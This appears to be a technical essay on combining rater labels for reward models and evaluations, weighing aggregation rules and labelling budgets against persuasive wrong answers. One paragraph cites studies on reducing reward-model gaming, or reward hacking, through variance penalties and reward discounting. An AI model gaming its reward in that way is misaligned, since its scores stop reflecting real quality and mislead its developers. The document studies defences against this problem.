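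Keeping the vote share makes most sense when raters disagree because of taste, values or different readings of an ambiguous question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that aggregation determines which of several legitimate interpretations the system can learn from. But an ordinary reward model may lose information about the disagreement even if the vote share is kept. Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models could distinguish strongly contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that gave each answer a single score reached 0.40 to 0.49, even when trained on every individual label. Their best models, which predicted a range of opinions for each answer, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

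A developer can instead penalise an answer when raters disagree about it, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of its ratings from their mean. The wrong answer about the Suez Canal has a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so its score becomes 5.5. If the dissenter had given it an 8 like most of the others, it would have scored 7.5. One objection therefore lowers the score by two points, compared with 0.7 points under the plain mean. This rule gives a lone dissenter far more influence, but it gives the same influence to a careless rater who enters a 3 by mistake.

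The penalty works against a dissenter who defends a good answer. Suppose six raters give a plain but correct answer a 4, and the seventh, who has checked the facts, gives it a 9. The mean rises to 4.7, but the penalty lowers the score to 3.0. The answer would have scored higher if the seventh rater had also given it a 4. Training on such scores would also favour a style that persuades everyone over one that persuades most people, because unanimous approval avoids the penalty.

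Penalizing disagreement between raters has had mixed results in tests on language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that subtracting the variance of an ensemble's scores from their mean substantially reduced the gaming of reward models, both in best-of-K selection and in reinforcement learning. In Afrin and Shihab's test on 120 mathematics problems, a panel of five judges chose a correct answer 13 times with a disagreement penalty and 12 times with the plain mean, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a similar discount for systems that learn by trial and error, but its tests use grid worlds and simulated control tasks.

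A lone dissenter has a real chance of changing the outcome only if the item goes to a specialist. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes an automated version, in which a stronger language model judges the pairs that a reward model is unsure about. The benefit depends on how the specialist judges the item. A historian who looks up the date will side with the dissenter, but a more capable judge who relies on the same impression of the text as the majority may side with them. Getting one more ordinary label after a split helps less, because the new label will usually be wrong too on an item that misleads 70% of raters.

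The dissenter's reason can be more useful to a specialist than the vote. A specialist can check a reason like "The canal opened in 1869" in a minute, but would have to find the error again if given only a label. However, an item reaches the specialist only if at least one rater objects. On items that mislead 95% of raters, a panel of three contains a dissenter only 14% of the time, and a panel of seven only 30%. To catch misleading items that no rater objects to, a developer would have to send the specialist some unanimous items as well.

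## Aggregation rules that use more than the count of votes

If six raters prefer a persuasive answer and a seventh knows that a date in it is wrong, a majority vote still counts all seven equally. Other aggregation rules also use information such as how reliable each rater seems to be, which raters tend to agree, or how each rater expects the others to vote. Some of these rules can select the minority's answer, whereas a penalty for disagreement can only lower a contested answer's score. This helps only if the minority answers they select are right more often than wrong.

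Most of these rules can be tested on one small panel. Seven raters judge the thousand pairs of answers from the earlier example, with the better answer appearing first or second at random. On the 800 ordinary items, each rater is independently right 75% of the time. On the 200 persuasive items, five raters always prefer the worse answer and the other two always prefer the better one, so the persuasive answers fool 71% of the panel, about the same share as before. A majority vote is right on 93% of the ordinary items and none of the persuasive ones, or 74% overall.

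In a harder version of the test, the persuasive answers fool all seven raters, so their labels look exactly as they would if all seven were right. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that when language models' errors are correlated, no rule that uses only the models' outputs can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

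### Weighting raters by their apparent accuracy

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for weighting raters in 1979. Each rater must have labelled many items, but the correct answers don't have to be known. The method starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority's choice, and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional ones. It then uses those error rates to weight the votes and produce better labels. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

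The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible label. If a rater is right with the same probability $p_j$ whichever answer is better, and either answer is equally likely to be better, the weighted vote becomes

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \sum_{j \text{ chose } A} w_j \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ chose } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

In the earlier panel of one expert and two weaker raters, the expert, who is right 90% of the time, gets a weight of 2.20, and the others, who are right 60% of the time, get 0.41 each. The expert therefore outvotes the other two together, which raises the panel's accuracy from 79% to 90%.

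Adding up the weights is correct only if the raters err independently given the truth, and on the test panel they don't. The five raters who fall for persuasion agree on all 200 persuasive items, so the provisional labels for those items are all wrong, and the two raters who see through the persuasion appear to be wrong on all of them. In a simple version of the method that picks the more probable label in each round, the five end up with an estimated accuracy of 82%, compared with a true accuracy of 60%, and the two end up with 56%, compared with a true accuracy of 80%.

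With these weights, the method also gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9% on every persuasive item, because it counts one shared mistake as five separate pieces of evidence. It is right on 72% of all items, slightly fewer than the majority vote.

The weighting formula would work if it used the raters' true accuracies, which a developer could measure on test items with known answers. The two better raters would then outvote the other five on every persuasive item, and the panel would be right on 92% of all items. The test items would have to include persuasive ones in realistic numbers, or all seven raters would appear equally accurate.

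*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on six datasets judged by panels of small language models. The method beat the majority vote on three datasets, by 3 to 10 percentage points, and did worse on the other three, by 15 points on two of them.

A developer can also estimate accuracy from how often raters agree, without provisional labels. If two raters choose between two options and err independently, they agree with probability

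$$a_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the first and second of three raters agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three are right more than half the time, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, infer accuracy from agreement in this way to weight the answers of several language models. They prove that these weights are the best possible if the accuracies are correct and the models' answers are independent given the truth.

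The test panel has a group of five raters and a group of two better raters. Two raters from the same group agree on 70% of items, but two raters from different groups agree on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. Weighting raters by the accuracies that best fit this pattern gives the two better raters no weight.

| Raters on the test panel | True accuracy | Dawid and Skene's estimate | Estimate from agreement |
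|---|---|---|---|
| Five who fall for persuasion | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| Two who see through it | 80% | 56% | 50% |

With four strong models, the weighted vote by Ai and colleagues was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote on three datasets, and it beat the best single model on two of them. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of the four models had picked the same wrong answer, the majority was right 17% of the time and the weighted vote 25%, so the weighted vote still got three quarters of them wrong. Kohli similarly found that better weighting closed little of the gap between nine real judges and nine independent ones.

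### Modelling the errors that raters share

Instead of assuming independence, a developer can estimate which raters tend to err together and discount their agreement. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model that physicists first used for magnets. If judge *j*'s vote $y_j$ is 0 or 1, the log-odds that the correct label is 1 are

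$$\gamma + \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, y_j + \sum_{\text{pairs } j,k} \beta_{jk}\, y_j\, y_k$$

The constant γ is the score before any votes are counted. The $\alpha_j$ weight individual votes, and the $\beta_{jk}$ add or subtract evidence when two judges both vote 1. If judges are linked in the same way whichever label is correct, the pair terms disappear and the best rule is a weighted vote with corrected weights. Otherwise, the pattern of agreement also provides evidence about the correct label.

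Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which ignoring the correlation between judges reverses the verdict. Judges 1 and 3 nearly always agree, but on this item they vote 0 and 1, and judge 2 votes 1. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 97%. The true probability is 4%, because this combination of votes almost never occurs when the label is 1. The example is artificial, since two of the judges are wrong more often than right, but it shows that knowing every judge's exact error rates is not enough to infer the right label.

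They also prove that adding judges doesn't solve the problem. For example, judges might make scattered errors on items whose correct label is 0, so the vote leans moderately towards 0, but swing together on items whose correct label is 1, producing a very lopsided vote that is usually for 1 but sometimes for 0. A rule that assumes independence treats a lopsided vote for 0 as overwhelming evidence for 0. If half the items have the label 1, and the judges swing the wrong way on a fifth of those, this rule's error rate approaches 10% as the panel grows. The best rule treats a very lopsided vote in either direction as a sign of label 1, and its error rate approaches zero.

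A similar rule might detect persuasion when raters judge single answers. If 75% of raters approved of a typical good answer and 95% approved of a persuasive wrong one, unusually high approval would be a warning. The developer would need items with known answers to discover this pattern. When raters compare two answers in random order, a lopsided vote can't show which one is better, because the cases where A is better and where B is better are mirror images.

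The proof also assumes that the links between judges are known exactly, while a developer has to estimate them from votes. On the test panel, the votes fit equally well whether five raters share a mistake on 200 items or the other two do. A model of dependence can show that five agreeing raters are much weaker evidence than five independent ones, which would reduce the false confidence of Dawid and Skene's method, but it can't determine from the votes which group is right.

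In tests with six language models as judges, the most flexible version of the aggregation model was right on 90% of items about whether a passage answered a question, 79% of items about toxic comments and 68% of items about the accuracy of summaries. A weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent reached 82%, 72% and 61%. The summary task is the closest of the three to judging persuasive wrong answers, because the incorrect summaries were written to resemble correct ones. On that task, the aggregation model beat the weighted vote by seven points but was still wrong on about a third of items.

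The CARE method of Zhao and colleagues looks for the causes of shared error. In simplified form, it treats judge *j*'s score for answer *i* as

$$x_{ij} = a_j q_i + b_j c_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $c_i$ is something else that sways the judges, such as length, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ measure how strongly judge *j* responds to each. The method can separate the two only if judges differ in how they respond to them. Suppose one judge adds the full bonus for a persuasive style to an answer's quality, and another adds half of it. If they score the Suez answer 8 and 6, the bonus must be 4 and the quality 4. If both added the full bonus, their scores could not separate quality from shared error.

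CARE also has to decide which of the hidden factors is quality. By default, it picks the one that accounts for most of what the judges' scores share, because it assumes that quality affects judges more strongly and more widely than anything else. A successful persuasive style breaks that assumption. On the test panel, the strongest shared factor is the one behind the five misled raters' votes, so CARE would adopt their verdict and ignore the other two raters. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is in doubt. This would work on the test panel if the people who supplied those ratings had checked the answers, but not if they had fallen for the same style.

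On six datasets of scores, CARE's errors were 5% to 33% smaller than those of a plain average. On five of six datasets of votes, one of its two versions was the most accurate method. But the better version varied by dataset, and on one dataset the weaker version was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for the majority vote. Many of these datasets use human ratings or votes as the correct answer, so a bias that people and language models share would count as quality.

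Zhao and colleagues also tested persuasive style by adding either emoji and formatting or a fake citation to answers without changing their meaning. CARE reduced the resulting change in scores by a little over a quarter compared with a plain average. In another test, judges saw the correct answer next to a worthless response, such as the single word "Solution". Majority votes accepted each of six kinds of worthless response 44% to 67% of the time. CARE cut the rate to zero for two of them, but it remained between 37% and 50% for the other four.

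### Asking raters to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each rater which answer is right and what share of the other raters will choose each answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than raters predicted on average. Unlike the weighting methods, the rule works on a single item and needs no record of each rater's past labels.

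The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expect most others to get it wrong. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, so the rule selects "no".

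Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The table follows their simplified model, in which ideally rational people give the same votes and state the same confidence on both questions.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
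| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because those numbers are the same for both. People's predictions of how others will vote differ between the questions, because they consider how many would say yes if the statement were true and how many if it were false. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough ideal raters, their rule always picks the answer that the available evidence best supports. That answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

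Over 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so rarely changed the result. In the art study, the rule corrected an error that experts share. Art professionals tend to guess low because expensive works are rare. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

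Whether this would work against persuasive answers depends on how raters expect others to vote. Suppose 70% of a large panel prefer the wrong answer about the Suez Canal, and those raters expect, on average, that 10% of the panel will choose the correct one. The correct answer gets 30% of the vote, so it wins if the whole panel's average prediction of its share is below 30%. That happens as long as the raters who chose it expect, on average, less than 77% of the panel to agree with them, so they don't have to foresee that most people will be fooled.

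A rater who knows the date from a history course can probably guess that many readers will miss the error, but one who spots a slip in a simple sum may expect everyone to notice it. The misled raters' predictions matter more because there are more of them. If they chose the persuasive answer hesitantly and expected an even split, the average prediction for the correct answer would be at least 35%, and that answer would lose whatever the others predicted. So the rule works best when persuasion leaves people sure that everyone will agree.

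The rule can also overturn a correct majority. If 75% of raters choose the right answer but raters predicted 85% on average, the wrong answer is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it. The rule can't help when persuasion fools everyone, because a wrong answer with 100% of the vote can't fall short of its predicted share. Prelec and colleagues didn't test answers written to persuade, so it is unknown how accurately raters would predict one another's reactions to them.

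For language models, the surprisingly popular rule has mostly failed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested it and four other rules, including majority voting and weighting by confidence, on five models that each answered every question 25 times. None of the rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On one set of expert-level questions, always choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct ones, but few of them both gave the correct answer and predicted that most others would get it wrong.

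Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code-review items and found the rule about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Its confidence levels were more realistic, so it may be more useful for deciding which labels to doubt than for choosing them. Ai and colleagues also found the rule did worse than majority voting for language models. They suggest that strong models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people, though the shared errors in Kohli's panel suggest that plenty remains.

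Developers who ask raters to rank several answers can use the extended version of surprisingly popular voting in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021). Raters predict only the answer or the ranking they expect from others, instead of making a prediction about every possible ranking.

### Requiring agreement between groups that usually differ

Another approach is to accept a label only when raters who usually disagree support it. Community Notes, the system that adds user-written context to posts on X, works on this principle. It predicts each rating of a note as

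$$\text{rating} = \mu + u_j + v_i + f_j\,g_i$$

where μ is a constant, $u_j$ is how generous rater *j* is in general, and $v_i$ is how helpful raters of all kinds find note *i*. The last term is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's and negative when they clash. The system estimates the viewpoints from past ratings. A note qualifies through a high $v_i$, so it can't succeed just because one large camp likes it.

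This rule passes an item only if the majority of the five raters and both of the other two choose the same answer. It does better on the test panel than any of the label-free weighting methods. The five raters agree with the other two no more often than chance, so a developer could identify the groups from the labels alone, without knowing which is more accurate. No persuasive items pass, but about 409 ordinary items do, and only about five of their labels are wrong. The rule leaves 591 items without a label, so the developer must drop them or send them to a specialist.

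If the 200 persuasive answers fool all seven raters, they all pass, and a third of the accepted labels are wrong. The rule can fail in the same way when persuasion fools only 70% of raters, if it fools 70% of each group. If it fools 95% of one group and 45% of the other, the average is still 70%, but most of the second group's raters reject the wrong answer, which blocks it.

The choice of groups therefore matters more than their number. Political camps are an obvious way to group raters for political questions, and the balanced panels in the study by Allen and colleagues benefited because Democrats and Republicans erred in opposite directions. But in Coppock's experiments, both parties shifted their views in the same direction when they read the same argument, and there is little reason to expect them to respond differently to a confident tone or a wrong date. For factual answers, it would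 make more sense to group raters by whether they check claims or what subjects they know. Even then, requiring the groups to agree can block correct answers that only the better-informed group recognises.

### Letting raters talk first

Panels normally keep raters separate, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* that discussion can make a crowd more accurate. At a live event, 5,180 people had 20 seconds to estimate each of several quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute to agree on each answer, and afterward gave individual estimates again.

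Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the answers of four discussion groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 individuals. An average of 1,400 estimates has almost no rater-specific error left, so the groups must have reduced the shared error. The study confirmed that the groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because error fell by less than 3% on questions that people answered twice without discussing them.

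Discussion moved estimates closer together within groups but further apart between groups, so keeping the groups separate and combining estimates across them helped. After the discussions, averaging the estimates of five people from five different groups was more accurate than averaging the whole audience's first estimates. A rating project could copy this by treating each group as one member of a panel.

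Nobody in this experiment was trying to make a wrong answer convincing. When someone is, the result depends on whether the raters who are right can convince the rest of their group. If persuasion misleads 70% of raters, a random group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one rater who is right, but only a 16% chance of having a correct majority. Suppose that groups with a correct majority always choose the right answer. If correct minorities never convinced their groups, 16% of groups would choose the right answer, compared with 30% of individual raters. If correct minorities always convinced their groups, 83% of groups would choose it. A large panel of groups would reach the right verdict if correct minorities prevailed slightly more than half the time.

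Raters who weren't misled probably have a good chance of convincing the others when they can prove their point, for example by looking up the date of the Suez Canal. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants rated shared arguments and joint reasoning as the most important part of their discussions, and following the people who sounded most confident as the second most important. This could help a persuasive answer whose supporters are sure of themselves. Misled raters can also repeat the answer's arguments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a wrong answer with an explanation changed far more minds than a wrong answer alone.

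When a persuasive answer has fooled every member of a group, no one enters the discussion with an objection. Discussion might still help with a problem that people can work out together, since Navajas and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups found the correct answer although no member had known it beforehand. If the question is about a date no one remembers, someone would have to become suspicious enough to look it up.

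## What extra labels cost and what they buy

Specialists, discussion groups and larger panels all cost money, so a developer who uses them on one item has less to spend on the others. Even a developer who uses none of them has to choose between collecting more labels per item and labelling more items.

### More raters or more items

Suppose a developer wants to know how many points better system X is than system Y on average. Raters read both systems' answers to a question and say how far ahead X's answer is. There are *N* items with *K* labels each, and every item gets new raters. If it costs $c_{\text{item}}$ to prepare an item and $c_{\text{label}}$ to buy a label, the total cost is

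$$N\,(c_{\text{item}} + K\,c_{\text{label}})$$

and the variance of the average lead that the raters report is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(A + \frac{B}{K}\right)$$

*B* is the variance of the rater-specific error. *A*, which extra raters can't average away, is the variance in X's true lead from item to item plus the variance of the shared error. More labels per item shrink only the *B* term, while more items shrink both.

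With a fixed budget, *N* is the budget divided by the cost of one item and its labels. The variance is then proportional to

$$\left(A + \frac{B}{K}\right)(c_{\text{item}} + K\,c_{\text{label}}) = A\,c_{\text{item}} + B\,c_{\text{label}} + A\,c_{\text{label}}\,K + \frac{B\,c_{\text{item}}}{K}$$

The first two terms don't depend on *K*. The third grows with *K* and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

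$$K = \sqrt{\frac{B}{A}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{label}}}}$$

If *B* is 4, *A* is 1 and an item costs as much as a label, the best *K* is 2, but it falls to 1 if shared error raises *A* to 4. The table shows the standard error (the square root of the variance) for a budget of 1,000 when items and labels cost 1 each.

| Labels per item | Items | Standard error if *A* = 1 | Standard error if *A* = 4 |
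|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 333 | 0.095 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.097 | 0.146 |
| 7 | 125 | 0.112 | 0.191 |

Shared error therefore favors buying fewer labels per item, because a second rater mostly repeats the first one's mistake, while a new item brings a new mistake. Buying more labels per item makes sense when items are expensive. If a specialist has to write each question and an item costs as much as nine labels, the best *K* rises to 6 when *A* is 1 and to 3 when *A* is 4.

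Changing *N* or *K* does not affect a constant tilt. If raters give X an extra half point on average because it writes more confidently, the tilt adds 0.25 to the squared error whatever the values of *N* and *K*, while the variance in the table is at most 0.037.

The formula also assumes new raters for every item. If one rater labels everything, that rater's personal liking for X's style acts like a tilt, and adding items doesn't reduce it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect using 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to chatbot answers. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in systems' scores that reflects lasting differences between the systems, and the usual target is 0.8. On the MT-Bench benchmark, a single judge drawn from six current models could reach at most 0.798, however many items it scored, and reaching 0.8 took five judges.

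When judges compared two answers instead of scoring them one at a time, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986. But this measure treats a preference shared by all judges as a real difference between systems. If every judge overrates confident answers, a confident system will reliably score high.

### Repeated labels in practice

In the classic study *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that repeated labels are worth buying when single labels are poor. They trained simple classifiers on 12 data sets after flipping some of the correct labels at random. On one data set, when labels were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 examples eventually produced a better classifier than buying new examples with one label each. When labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to relabel, buying new examples worked better. When an example cost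 three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per example beat one on 11 data sets and tied on the other.

In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to relabel old examples. In both studies the researchers added the noise themselves. Sheng and colleagues made every example equally hard and every error independent, but warned that real labellers would probably make correlated errors.

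In an early RLHF project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

That gain is about what independent errors would produce. If labellers and researchers each matched a common standard 83% of the time, any two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three labellers would match a researcher 78% of the time. The figures don't show whether the common standard was right.

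The strongest case for single labels is a mathematical result in Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024). It applies when a developer wants to know which of two classifiers is more often right on questions with two possible answers. For example, the classifiers could be reward models that each pick the better of two answers. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items identifies the better classifier more often than majority labels on fewer items. For smaller budgets, they searched more than four billion combinations of settings and found no exception.

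In a rough calculation where labels are right 75% of the time, the better classifier's measured lead is on average half its true lead. Using the majority of three labels raises this to 69% of the true lead, a 38% improvement. But with a fixed number of labels, collecting three per item leaves a third as many items, which makes the chance error 73% larger.

The theorem doesn't cover training or measuring one classifier's exact accuracy. It assumes that unlabelled items cost almost nothing, that each label is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and that label errors don't systematically favour the worse classifier. Persuasive style can break the last assumption.

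Suppose reward model X is right on all 200 persuasive items in the thousand-item example and on 680 of the 800 ordinary ones. Reward model Y is right on every ordinary item but wrong on every persuasive one. X is right 88% of the time and Y 80%. They disagree on 320 items, where single labels match X about 90 times and Y about 230 times. Majorities of seven match X about 34 times and Y about 286 times. Y is less accurate but matches the labels more often in both cases, and its lead is larger when the developer pays for seven labels per item.

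Extra labels can correct the comparison if a slim majority of raters are right on the persuasive items. If raters were right 55% of the time on those items, one label per item would still favour Y, but the majority vote of a very large panel would favour X. The verdict would change at about 70 raters per item, far more than most developers would pay for.

Studies of reproducibility sometimes recommend many more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons of two models, using disagreement patterns from five real sets of labels. The best number of raters per item was usually one or very few when the comparison used majority labels, and usually above ten when it used the full spread of opinion. For social media comments labelled for toxicity, comparing majority labels took 2,500 labels, with one per comment, while comparing the full spread took only 1,000 labels, but with 120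 per comment.

A thousand labels at 120 per comment cover about eight comments, too few to represent what people post online. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected labels because that would have cost too much. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), likewise found that as many as 100 responses per item could be the best use of a fixed budget. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulations that accounted for each rater's habits across items needed larger budgets and more raters. On one measure, the best number of raters per item for a set of chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100.

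These studies measure whether a second test would give the same result as the first. A shared error would recur in the second test, so a result can be highly reproducible and still wrong.

The total number of raters matters as well as the number per item. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) analyses reward models that learn the tastes of individual people. Its limit on the model's error is lowest when every training example comes from a different rater. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many labels each gives. But methods that estimate each rater's reliability need enough labels from each one. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons, but spreading a small number of comparisons over many judges could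 make it worse.

### What developers pay

Label prices depend heavily on the task. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. The study budgeted $0.004 for one rater's judgment of one input, so two raters on each of 90 inputs came to $0.72 per description. At most budgets, two raters per input were best, or one if the calculation could start from another model's estimate. The researchers were presenting an economical method of evaluation, so they had an interest in showing how little such labels can cost.

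Comparing two long chatbot answers takes far more work. Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with delivery in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. At that price, 100,000 labels would cost $5 each, and 20,000 would cost $25 each. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the crowd price. Buyers have reason to complain about cost and quality, as Lambert does, estimating that developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model. Buyers also have to book work requiring mathematics or programming expertise weeks ahead.

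Labels also go out of date quickly. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one. A developer who trains in several rounds therefore has to buy new labels as the model changes, and repeat any accuracy test of the panel.

Cheap labels help most when the budget is small. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested mixtures of weak and better labels for training a language model, at several assumed prices. With $17 to spend, the best method reached 75% accuracy if weak labels cost one cent each and 58% if they cost 50 cents. With $1,025, the price of weak labels made almost no difference to the best result.

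Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and that the opposite is true of labels from language models. In the budget formula, that means a larger *B* for people and a larger *A* for models, so it makes more sense to buy a second human label than a second model label. But human errors aren't always mostly noise. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, about half the variance in evaluators' errors appeared to be shared.

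### Buying a third label only after a split

A developer who wants the majority of three labels doesn't always have to buy all three. If the first two raters agree, the third can't change the result. The developer can therefore buy two labels and pay for a third only if they differ. When an item misleads a share *m* of raters, the average number of labels is

$$2 + 2m(1-m)$$

| Kind of item | Raters it misleads | Items that get a third label | Average labels | First two raters agree on the wrong answer |
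|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 37.5% | 2.375 | 6% |
| Persuasive | 70% | 42% | 2.42 | 49% |
| Very persuasive | 95% | 9.5% | 2.095 | 90% |

In the thousand-item example, the developer buys about 2,384 labels instead of 3,000 and gets the same verdicts. But very persuasive items get the fewest labels, because raters who fall for the same answer agree with one another. Skipping the third label doesn't make the verdicts on those items any worse, since it wouldn't have changed them, but it moves money from the most misleading items to items where raters are already objecting.

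Dorner and Hardt mention that this scheme might make several labels per item competitive, but they don't analyse it. By the same rough calculation as before, with labels that are right 75% of the time, one label per item is still the best way to compare two classifiers if items are free. The scheme becomes better than single labels once preparing an item costs more than about half as much as a label. Always buying three labels becomes better than buying one only once an item costs about 1.25 times as much as a label.

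More elaborate versions keep collecting labels until confidence in the result is high enough. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) reports that, with simulated labellers, such a method labelled about 50% more images on the same budget in one test and 23% more in another.

Sheng and colleagues found that the simplest approach of this kind, which always sends the next label to the item with the most evenly split vote, put most of its labels on a small set of items whose votes happened to be mixed. It never returned to items whose labels all agreed but were wrong. They improved on it by calculating how uncertain each result was, since three matching labels are weak evidence when each is right only 60% of the time. They also prioritized items that were hard to classify for a model trained on the labels. With both changes, the classifiers' average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with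 73.7% when every item got labels in turn.

The second change could send an item back for review even when all the raters agreed. If three raters chose a confidently worded wrong answer, a model trained on other items might still flag it. But if raters had favored persuasive answers throughout the training data, the model would have learned to favor the same style and would not flag the item.

### The same money spent four ways

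Suppose the developer in the thousand-item example already has three labels per item, the majority is right on 718 items, and the developer can afford another 2,000 labels. The developer can add two raters similar to the first three to every item, or two of a different kind who are right equally often on ordinary and persuasive items. A third option is to spend the money on external checks. If each check costs as much as 20 labels and always finds the better answer, the developer can check 100 items chosen at random.

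| How the developer spends the money | Change in correct labels on ordinary items | On persuasive items | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more similar raters per item | +42 | −11 | +32 |
| Two raters who are right 75% of the time on both kinds | +42 | +47 | +89 |
| Two raters who are right 60% of the time on both kinds | −14 | +26 | +12 |
| External checks on 100 random items | +12 | +16 | +28 |

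(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the first row.)

Adding two raters similar to the existing ones corrects many labels on ordinary items but makes the labels on persuasive items slightly less accurate. Adding raters who are just as accurate on ordinary items but don't fall for persuasion gains almost three times as many correct labels. Even if their labels cost twice as much, so that the developer could add them to only half the items, the gain would be about 45 correct labels.

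Raters who make different errors don't necessarily improve a panel. Raters who are right 60% of the time on both persuasive and ordinary items help with the persuasive ones, but they reduce accuracy on the ordinary ones so much that adding two more raters like those already on the panel would work better. Anand found a similar problem with language models. Judges from different model families disagreed more than twice as much as judges from the same family, yet mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed.

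The checks correct slightly fewer labels than two similar raters would. They would correct more than the raters if a check cost less than about 18 labels. Looking up when the Suez Canal opened might cost less than that, while reviewing a long program could cost far more.

Checking a random sample also lets the developer estimate the panel's error rate and look for patterns in its errors, which the votes alone don't allow. The developer would find the panel wrong on about 28 of the 100 items checked, which puts the error rate for the whole set between 19% and 37%. About 16 of those errors would be among the 20 persuasive items in the sample. If the developer noticed that these wrong answers shared a confident tone, they could focus the next round of checks on confident answers.

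Whether to check the items raters disagree on first depends on how persuasive the wrong answers are. If wrong answers mislead 70% of raters, checking 100 disputed items would find about 35 errors, compared with 28 for 100 items chosen at random. If they mislead 95%, checking 100 disputed items would find about 29 errors, compared with about 32 for a random sample. A developer doesn't know in advance how persuasive the wrong answers will be, so it is safer to spend at least part of the money on a random sample that includes unanimous items.

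External checks have a much larger advantage when the developer is comparing two systems and raters have a constant tilt towards one of them. Take the earlier comparison of X and Y with one label on each of 500 items, where *A* is 4 and *B* is 4. Suppose shared error makes up 3 of the 4 in *A*, and raters also favour X's style by half a point on average. Then the typical error in X's measured lead is 0.52 points. Spending another 2,000 on a thousand more items with one label each would reduce the error only to 0.51.

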